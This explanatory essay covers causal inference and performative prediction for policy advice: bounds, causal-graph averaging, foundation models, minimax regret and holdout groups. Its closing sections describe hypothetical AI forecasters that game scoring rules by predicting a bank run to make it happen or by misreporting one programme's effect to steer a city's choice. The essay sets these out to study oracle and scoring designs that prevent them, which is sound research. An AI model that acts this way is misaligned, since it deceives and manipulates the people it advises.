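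Somebody still has to choose the limit on d, because it can't be calculated from the records. In the poll, if we assume that people who didn't answer differed from those who did by at most 10 points, Trump's support would be between about 45% and 64%, a range still too wide to call an election. Dominitz and Manski suggest that pollsters could justify a tighter limit by following up with people who didn't respond and studying past errors. The city could do something similar by interviewing families that turned the programme down.

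*Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) presents a pretrained model that returns these ranges for a new dataset without a fresh computation each time. An official could use it to try many limits in a few minutes, but would still have to judge which limit to believe.

### Keeping several causal graphs, with weights

A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Suppose the city also recorded how involved parents were in their children's schooling, and found that joiners did no better than equally involved families outside the programme. Two graphs fit this, as in the example of the job-training course:

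programme → involvement → doing well

programme ← involvement → doing well

The effect is +20 in the upper graph and zero in the lower one. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) analyzes the same pattern and concludes that even unlimited observational data can't show which of the two values is correct.

Instead of picking one graph, an adviser can keep both and give each a weight. *CausalGuard* (2026) bases the weights on how well each graph fits the data and on how strongly someone believed in each arrow beforehand. Roughly,

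weight of a graph ∝ fit to the data × prior belief in its arrows

If an expert is 80% sure that the arrow runs from the programme to involvement, and both graphs fit equally well, the graphs get weights of 80% and 20%. Reporting both graphs with their weights is more honest than reporting only the likelier one. With records on 10,000 families, an adviser who used only the likelier graph would report an effect of 18 to 22 points with 95% confidence, and the official would not learn of the 20% chance that the programme does nothing.

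The average effect would be 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 0 = 16 points, which is not the effect in either graph. *Bayesian estimation of causal effects from observational categorical data* (2025) shows the same thing in simulated data. As the sample grows, the probability concentrates on separate values, one for each effect that the graphs allow. An adviser should report these values and their weights, because the average is useful for comparing budgets but describes poorly what might happen.

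A more serious objection is that the 80% came from the expert and the calculation did not change it, so if the expert was guessing, the result is also a guess. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) describes methods for producing well-calibrated weights as perhaps the most critical research need before people can use this kind of averaging in practice. Sometimes a simple fact is more useful than an expert's weight. If the city had measured parents' involvement before the programme began, the programme could not have caused it, and the upper graph could be ruled out.

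### The Scientist AI proposal

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to build an AI system that reasons this way about everything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the design, called Scientist AI. One part would generate causal theories that explain the available data, and another would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions. The system would have no goals of its own, and the researchers intend it mainly as a safer alternative to AI agents that act in the world.

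Each theory T gets a weight based on how well it predicts the data D and how briefly someone could write it down:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × 2^(−length of T in bits)

Each extra bit needed to write down a theory halves its starting weight. Suppose the theory that an unrecorded advantage explains the whole gap between families takes three more bits to write than the theory that the programme works. It then starts with an eighth of the other theory's weight. Since both fit the records equally well, the system would assign the programme about an 89% chance of working.

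That number comes entirely from the preference for short theories. Dominitz and Manski say they know of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and here the preference favours the conclusion that a careful adviser should question. The 2025 paper accepts that the choice of language for writing theories matters, and that whether the method is neutral enough between theories is an open question. However, a Scientist AI could learn from randomised trials of similar programmes as well as from one city's records, and many of those trials would show how far a raw gap can mislead.

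*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds two features that would suit a policy adviser. The system would record most of what it reads as somebody's claim. For example, a city's press release would count as evidence that the city said its programme worked, and the system would estimate separately whether the programme did work. The system would also withhold an answer if it predicted that giving it carried too high a risk of harm.

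Bengio and colleagues call a system "honest" if its probabilities don't depend on the effects its answers would have. They acknowledge that such probabilities can still be wrong if the starting weights are bad or there is too little data, and their safety proof doesn't cover harm from such honest mistakes. They also set requirements for sorting claims from facts but don't supply a finished method. Their proposal is a reasonable account of how an adviser should hold its beliefs, but it doesn't yet offer a tested way to get the weights right.

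### Models that return a range of effects

Some smaller systems already answer causal questions with a distribution over possible effects. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes neural networks that can estimate effects in a new dataset without further training. Developers train many of these networks in advance on simulated datasets, where the true effect is known. A user supplies the records and gets the distribution almost at once.

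The simulated worlds still contain assumptions. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) notes that the existing models differ mainly in which causal structures those worlds contain. If hidden causes never influenced who got treated in the training worlds, the model will count the families' 20-point gap as an effect, and an official would struggle to find that out from the answer.

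The distributions can also be much too narrow. Schulman, Bynum and Wald (2026), in *Unit-level aggregation breaks coverage in causal foundation models*, tested one of these systems, CausalPFN, on 40 standard datasets with 4,802 cases each. Its 95% intervals for the average effect should have contained the true value in about 38 datasets, but did so in 18, and in only 8 after an optional step meant to improve calibration.

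CausalPFN estimates an effect for each case and combines the errors as if they were independent. But a model that has misjudged how the data arose will tend to be wrong about everybody in the same direction. If σ² is the typical squared error for one case and ρ is the correlation between errors on different cases, the expected squared error of the average over k cases is

(σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

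Although ρ was only 0.02 in these datasets, the second bracket comes to about 97 with 4,802 cases, so the average is typically off by almost ten times as much as it would be if the errors were independent. Schulman and colleagues added a component that predicts the effect for the whole group. Two versions of it captured the true average in 90% and 89% of 240 datasets, compared with 53% for CausalPFN. That is a large improvement, but none of the test datasets had hidden confounding, the main problem with the family programme.

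Bellot and Dhir (2026) address that problem in *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification*. Their model learns from simulated worlds that include every way the data could have arisen. For the programme, each family would either join or not, and would be one of four types: it does well regardless, does badly regardless, does well only with the programme, or does well only without it. That makes eight combinations, and the model's range should cover every mix of them that fits the records.

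In tests with two yes-or-no variables, the model's ranges contained the true value at least 99% of the time. With 400 records, the ranges were as narrow as those from an established method, and the model took 25 milliseconds instead of 1.5 seconds. However, a simple formula already gives the answer in such small cases, and larger cases quickly become harder. For example, an outcome with five yes-or-no causes can respond to them in more than four billion ways.

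Bellot and Dhir note that the ends of the range come from the data, while the shape of the distribution inside it can depend on the simulated worlds. An adviser should therefore report the ends but not the peak. They also warn that earlier models may give invalid ranges because their training leaves out some possibilities. One of these models is Dhir's own, from *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (2025), which averages over possible causal graphs.

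Dominitz and Manski doubt that the current kind of AI will do better than people at finding believable assumptions about missing outcomes. They also say they found no machine-learning work on missing data that reports ranges based on weak assumptions. That looks too sweeping, since Bellot and Dhir cite examples from 2021 and 2022 that do this for causal effects. But their main point, that faster computing can't recover an outcome nobody observed, holds for all these models.

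### Turning a range into a decision

With a range of −42 to +58, the city can't know whether to expand the programme or close it. It could choose by minimax regret. The regret of a decision is how much worse it turns out than the best decision would have, and the city would pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose the city gives the programme to a share s of families, chosen at random. If the true effect is +58, the regret is (1 − s) × 58, because some families missed out. If it is −42, the regret is s × 42, because some families were harmed. The worst case is smallest when the two are equal:

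(1 − s) × 58 = s × 42, so s = 0.58

| Families given the programme | Regret if the effect is +58 | Regret if the effect is −42 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 0 |
| 58% | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| All | 0 | 42 |

Splitting the families reduces the worst regret to about 24 families in 100. It also produces an experiment. With 1,000 families, 580 in the programme and 420 outside it, the city could measure the effect to within about six percentage points after a year, if families stayed in the group they were drawn for. The city could then give everyone whichever option had worked better.

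The share depends heavily on the assumptions. The rule gives the programme to 32% of families if the range is −42 to +20, and to all families if it is 0 to +20. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) explains that the rule treats everyone the same only when one option is at least as good as the other in every possible case.

Other reasonable rules give different answers. A cautious city that compared only the worst outcomes would close the programme, because at worst 28% of families do well with it and 30% without it. A city that trusted the 80% and 20% weights would expect a gain of 16 points and include everyone. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) shows that penalising large regrets more heavily leads to a split however narrow the range is. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds that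 when the range is wide compared with the sampling error, infinitely many rules can achieve the smallest worst regret. Manski accepts that such rules can make a choice reasonable but cannot prove that it is the best, so an adviser should name the rule it used and say what the others would recommend.

### Whether a city should choose families at random

A random draw is easiest to defend when the programme has too few places for the families who want them. Some families have to miss out, and a draw gives each the same chance. If the city could afford to include everyone, using a draw would mean withholding a programme that might help and experimenting on people who may not have agreed to take part. The city should at least tell them about the draw, let them refuse, and set a date for acting on the result.

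The calculation also gives equal weight to harming a family and failing to help one. Many people would disagree with that, especially when the government causes the harm. If the city counted harm double, it would set (1 − s) × 58 equal to s × 84, and the share would fall to 41%.

The minimax-regret rule becomes dangerous if officials apply it to the widest possible range of outcomes when they have knowledge that would narrow it. In the pneumonia project of the 1990s, about 89% of the patients survived in hospital, and the team had no records of treatment at home. With no assumptions, survival at home could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the rule would send 11% of patients home at random, including people with severe pneumonia. Any doctor could have ruled out sending those people home. A random split is much easier to accept for a parenting course with no known dangers.

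Politicians may dislike the idea for other reasons. They would have to admit in public that they don't know whether the programme works, and explain to a family without a place why the family next door got one. Manski wrote in 1995 that the public tends to reward simple analyses with unequivocal recommendations. The city could avoid some of the resentment between neighbours by randomising whole neighbourhoods, as the GiveDirectly experiment in Kenya did with villages, but it would then measure the effect less precisely.

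### What a piece of advice should contain

Officials may not use advice that is stated with this much uncertainty. The agencies in the earlier cases gave their staff scores, maps or recommendations, not ranges of effects, so their experience is only indirect evidence. It is discouraging, though, because caseworkers in the job-seekers' pilot largely ignored the tool's advice and child-welfare workers disregarded mid-range risk scores. Manski reports that climate scientists combine their models into a single forecast partly because they think policy-makers need one, but this is an impression and doesn't test how policy-makers respond.

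This is a reason to keep the advice short and put the action first. For the family programme, it could fit in a table.

| Part of the advice | What the city would read |
|---|---|
| Action and alternative | Offer places to 58% of families by lottery next year, compared with closing the programme or opening it to all |
| Range of effects | Between 42 fewer and 58 more families in every hundred doing well |
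| Assumptions | None for that range. If keener families joined, the best case is 20 more. If struggling families joined, the worst case is 20 more |
| Who might be harmed | Possibly parents who lose paid hours to attend. The records can't show how many |
| What would change the advice | Recruitment files showing who joined and why, or a clear difference between the lottery groups after a year |

A programme or model should be compared with what the city would actually do without it. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an agency would do without a predictive tool, such as following fixed priority rules or leaving the choice to staff. A programme or model can fall short of an ideal and still be better than this alternative.

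The row on harm matters even if the average effect is good. Suppose a perfect trial found that 70% of families did well with the programme and 50% without it. The programme might have helped 20 families in every hundred and harmed none, or helped 50 and harmed 30. The trial can't show which, because no family can be observed both with and without the programme. The city would have to look for harm directly, for example by asking families who left early what went wrong.

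A language model could fill in most of this table from the three recorded percentages and a few questions about recruitment. It should do so without being asked, since models often leave out causal doubts when someone only wants a plan. The city should also agree on the last row, including a specific number, before the lottery, so that nobody can change the threshold once the results are in. For example, it could decide to close the programme if families in it are doing less than five points better after a year.

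## How to keep advice from making itself true

Even a carefully worded forecast can change what it forecasts. Suppose a model predicts that 80% of pupils at a school will fail their exams. The education authority gives up on the school and withdraws its extra tutors, and 80% fail. If the model had predicted 20%, the authority would have kept the tutors and 20% would have failed. Either forecast would prove accurate, so the authority can't use accuracy to choose between a model that predicts 80% and one that predicts 20%.

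### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem its usual mathematical form. (Juan Perdomo later led the study of Wisconsin's dropout warnings.) They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that follows once people use that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model people use. A performative prediction changes them, so the error to worry about is the model's error on the data it helps to produce:

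PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ measures the model's error on a case Z. A model is *stable* if retraining it on the data that result from its use produces the same model. It is *optimal* if no other model has a lower PR.

The two can differ. Suppose teachers work harder with pupils they expect to pass, so that a pupil's chance of passing is 60% plus a fifth of the forecast. (The numbers are invented, but the structure follows an example in the paper.) A forecast of 50% gives the pupil a 70% chance. The retrained model then forecasts 70%, which raises the chance to 74%. With further retraining, the forecast settles at 75%, which is the stable forecast because it matches the pupil's resulting chance of passing.

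If ℓ is the squared error, the optimal forecast is 83%. The pupil's real chance is then only about 77%, but the higher forecast makes the result more certain and so easier to predict, which lowers the expected squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. Retraining doesn't reach this forecast because each round fits the latest data without accounting for how a different forecast would change them.

"Optimal" here means only the lowest error. Suppose 30% of pupils would fail with tutors and 90% without. The expected squared error would be 0.21 for an accurate forecast that led the school to keep the tutors and 0.09 for one that led it to remove them, so the optimal model would be the one that led the school to remove them.

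### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

where ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes, γ is the least curvature of the error function, and β limits how fast its slope can change. Roughly, the model's influence must be weak enough. Otherwise retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, any forecast below 50% makes an event certain and any other forecast prevents it, so the retrained model alternates between 0% and 100% forever.

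*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes later proofs that extend these results to several models that retrain at once, and to generative models trained partly on their own output, as long as that output is a small enough share of the data. But Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, warn that retraining can end at different stable models depending on where it starts, including the one with the highest error.

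Finding an optimal model is harder than finding a stable one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that checking whether a model is stable requires only the data that model produces, while checking whether it is optimal requires knowing what data every other possible model would have produced. A school authority can't try every model on its pupils to find out.

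Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle even when a model's influence is strong. He assumes that the average outcome is a fixed part s plus β times the forecast, and adds a penalty δ for large forecasts. Each round then gives

new forecast = (s + β × old forecast) / (1 + δ)

This converges whenever β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes it converge however strong the influence is. The penalty distorts the size of the forecasts, so analysts have to correct it.

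Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the influence. In the pupil example, which had no penalty, the forecasts went from 50% to 70% to 74%. The first change was 20 points and the second was 4, so β is 4/20, or 0.2. The fixed part is 70 − 0.2 × 50 = 60%. But this calculation fails if anything else changes between rounds, as it usually does in a school. It also doesn't suit an authority that withdraws tutors at a cutoff, because the outcome then jumps instead of rising steadily with the forecast.

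### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Some forecasts prevent what they predict. As *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out, a warning about a disease can prompt action that stops the disease from spreading, and the warning then looks wrong. Fybish and Susnjak add that the public may trust the next warning less.

Retraining a model on data collected after people have acted on its predictions can undo the benefit of those actions. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, use flu as an example. A high estimate of the risk leads to widespread vaccination, flu becomes rarer, and a new estimate based on the latest data is low, which makes vaccination seem unnecessary.

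*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment but whose stable forecast is 30%. This could happen if doctors treat patients more intensively when the forecast is higher, so that each point of forecast risk lowers the real risk by two-thirds of a point. A forecast of 30% would then lower the real risk by 20 points, from 50% to 30%, matching the forecast.

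| Model | Forecast risk | Real risk after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 17% |
| Second | 17% | 39% |
| Third | 39% | 24% |
| Stable | 30% | 30% |

The patient is safest under the first model, even though it looks the least accurate. The stable model's forecast is exactly right, but the patient's risk is nearly twice as high. A 30% risk might be a reasonable compromise if treatment is scarce or unpleasant, but nobody chose it. If the response were stronger, cutting risk by one percentage point for each point of forecast risk, the forecasts would swing between 50% and zero forever. Liley and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the response is strong enough.

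### A separate forecast for each action

An adviser could avoid the school's problem by reporting that 20% of pupils will fail with tutors and 80% without. In the notation used for the pneumonia patients, it would report P(fail | do(a)) for each action a. The authority's choice can't make either number true or false, because each is conditional on a particular choice.

*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) does this for a woman whose baseline cardiovascular risk is 16.9%. Her predicted risk falls to 12.6% with statins, to 15.2% if a change of diet lowers her body mass index by five units, and to 6.2% if treatment brings all her modifiable risk factors to healthy levels. The model starts from her baseline risk and applies an estimated effect for each change, so these forecasts are only as good as those estimates. The school authority would likewise need evidence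 of the tutors' effect, which past exam results alone may not provide.

The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who asks how much he would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants, without saying what he would order. A forecast that he won't enjoy the meal could lead him to order something cheap, which he then doesn't enjoy. Telling teachers that 80% of their pupils would fail without tutors might likewise discourage them even if the tutors stayed.

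### Leaving some people unscored

An institution can keep some of its data free of the model's influence by having staff handle a randomly chosen share of cases, called a holdout group, without the model. It then retrains the model only on those cases. Patients who were scored but not treated can't substitute for a holdout group, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues work out how large the group should be. If N people come through the system and n of them are held out, the total harm is

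k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

where k₁ is the average harm to someone without a score and k₂(n) is the average harm to someone with a score from a model trained on n people. A larger group makes the model better for everyone else but leaves more people without it.

They apply this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For a region with 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimate that the best holdout group would have about 10,000 women, or 2.6%. A second method gave about 13,000. They didn't have the original patients' records, so they used synthetic data designed to resemble them. If doubling the data halves a model's squared error, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a region four times as large would need to hold out only twice as many women.

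The women held out would get ordinary care, but some might miss aspirin that the score would have prompted. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that a holdout group confines the harm to a few people, whereas updating a model without one makes the scores worse for everybody. Their argument is good when the score adds a little to decent care, but much weaker when going without a score could lead to someone's death. The researchers accept that some institutions will have to make do with a less accurate model.

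Comparing the two groups' outcomes also shows whether the score helps, but this may need a larger group. If 10,000 women are cared for without the score and about 2.4% develop pre-eclampsia, the hospital can estimate the rate without the score only to within about 0.3 percentage points, so it could miss a small benefit.

A holdout group removes the model's influence but not the staff's. In the pneumonia project, doctors would still have sent asthmatic patients in a holdout group to intensive care, and a model trained on that group would still have rated them as safe.

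### Recording and correcting for the model's influence

An institution unwilling to leave anyone out can try to work out what the model changed. Staff would record each forecast, who saw it, and what they did next. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that this is enough in medicine, because it is hard to tell how much a score influenced a complicated decision, even when the decision is on file. Doctors could write down their plan before seeing the score, which would make the score's influence clearer but take time on every case.

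With good records, analysts can correct the data before retraining. Suppose 20% of patients who had a follow-up visit from a nurse returned to hospital. Their risk without a visit would have been 40% if visits prevent half of all returns, but about 27% if visits prevent a quarter. Any error in the estimated effect of visits therefore carries over into the new model. The urn correction for police patrols avoids this problem because the police know how likely they were to visit each area.

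Liley and colleagues suggest three ways to update a model safely: this kind of causal modelling, a holdout group, or fixing in advance what staff will do at each score. The third lets analysts know how each patient's treatment followed from the forecast. But staff can then no longer overrule a bad score, and in medicine the tool may fall under the rules for medical devices.

### Judging a model by what happens to people

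Liley and colleagues also write down what the institution is usually trying to do:

minimise E[Y], with the average cost of the interventions no higher than C

Y is 1 if the bad outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't, and C is the budget. The goal doesn't include the forecast's accuracy. A hospital that judged its models this way would prefer the first model in the table above to the stable one, if it could afford the treatment. It would also be less likely to keep a harmful model just because the model's ranking of patients had improved. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a harmful model's ranking can improve.

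Measuring outcomes takes longer than measuring accuracy and requires a fair comparison, such as a trial. Without a trial, a hospital can compare patients just above and just below the score that triggers help, as the researchers did with Wisconsin's warning labels. This is harder if the model keeps learning, because one patient's outcome can change the next patient's score and therefore their treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) addresses this by comparing patients who would have had similar scores under each version of the model. The method, designed for a clinic that tries to prevent falls among older people, tests the score and the help together, as the Georgia State advising trial did.

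### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

AI safety researchers worry about a stronger version of the problem, in which a system chooses its forecasts *because* issuing them will make them come true. Ordinary training on past records doesn't reward this, since the model's predictions can't change those records. Hudson lists several ways it could arise anyway, including selection. For example, if an authority tried ten models and kept whichever proved most accurate in use, it could end up with one whose forecasts are self-fulfilling.

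Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a design for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Now and then, at random, a machine hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and scores the answer. The oracle gets no reward for any answer that people read:

reward = I × S(F, o)

I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, and S scores the answer o against the true result F. The oracle gets the most reward by predicting what will happen if nobody sees its answer. It gains nothing from influencing readers, because it is rewarded only when its answer is hidden. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by drawing the design as a causal diagram.

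In effect, the hidden answers are a holdout group. If the school authority would keep the tutors when it had no forecast, the oracle would predict that 20% of pupils will fail; if the authority would withdraw them, it would predict 80%. The authority would still need to know which of these decisions the forecast was based on.

The guarantee holds only if the oracle can't tamper with the scoring machine. Also, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question when an answer is hidden, because people would then act on the second answer. Finally, it must be possible to observe the result while the answer is hidden. For example, an oracle can't learn whether a new drug works unless somebody tests the drug even when the answer is hidden.

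Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If people read the forecast for a company, its profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course to make 6 would therefore make 7.8 if the oracle forecast 6. A small neural network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody read its forecasts, but it stayed wrong about companies whose forecasts people read.

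That makes the design poor for predicting share prices but good for warnings, since people want warnings to tell them what will go wrong if they do nothing new. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) says that predictions of risks should become "self-negating prophecies". Its version hides answers only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. Users would still get every answer, but the answers would depend on how well that world matched the real one.

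### Scoring forecasts that influence events

A proper scoring rule is a way of marking forecasts that gives the best expected score to an honest one. For a yes-or-no event with forecast p and true chance q, the quadratic rule gives an expected score of

2 × (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)) − p² − (1 − p)²

If q is fixed, this is highest when p equals q. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what happens when q depends on p. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run after a forecast p is

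q = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three forecasts make themselves exactly true. The table adds the forecast with the highest expected score, calculated from the two formulas.

| Forecast chance of a run | Real chance afterwards | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

An AI system that chose its forecasts to maximise this score would announce that a run was certain, which would be slightly wrong and very harmful.

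Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule avoids this problem in general. For yes-or-no events, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But under such rules, the reward for accuracy varies enormously with the chance of the event. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy when the chance was near two-thirds, and a few cents when it was near a half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can reduce the error below a certain level, which depends on how much influence the forecast has. The only tests were simulations with simple, made-up relationships between forecasts and events, and errors of more than 5 to 10% were common in them.

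Honest forecasts are easier to get if the system treats the chance of the event as fixed while it chooses each forecast, then updates that chance and repeats. Bengio and colleagues want their Scientist AI to have similar independence. Like retraining, this process leads to a forecast that agrees with the outcome, but it won't necessarily reach the better one if there are two. In the bank example, a first forecast just below 60% would fall to 10%, and one just above 60% would rise to 90%.

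Asking for a separate forecast for each action also tempts the forecaster to steer the choice towards the action whose results are easier to predict. Hudson describes a case that amounts to a city choosing between programme A, which helps half of its participants, and programme B, which helps a quarter. Results under B are easier to predict, so under a common logarithmic scoring rule an honest forecaster expects a score of −0.69 if the city chooses A and a better score, −0.56, if it chooses B. The forecaster can therefore gain by claiming that A helps only 20% of participants. The city then chooses B and never finds out that the claim was false.

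Hudson proposes using two forecasters and subtracting each one's score from the other's. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the city towards a more predictable programme, because doing so raises both scores equally. If one forecaster lies about A, the other can win by telling the truth. Hudson proves that the city will then choose the best action and get honest forecasts for it, assuming that both forecasters know the true chances and that the city follows a suitable rule for combining their answers. The forecasters have less reason to be accurate about actions the city doesn't take.

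In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained without this competition became better at predicting the results of the chosen actions and worse at predicting the results of the others. With competition, accuracy rose across all the actions, and the simulated user ended up better off. Hudson says the next step is to run tests on more complex problems, especially with real-world data.
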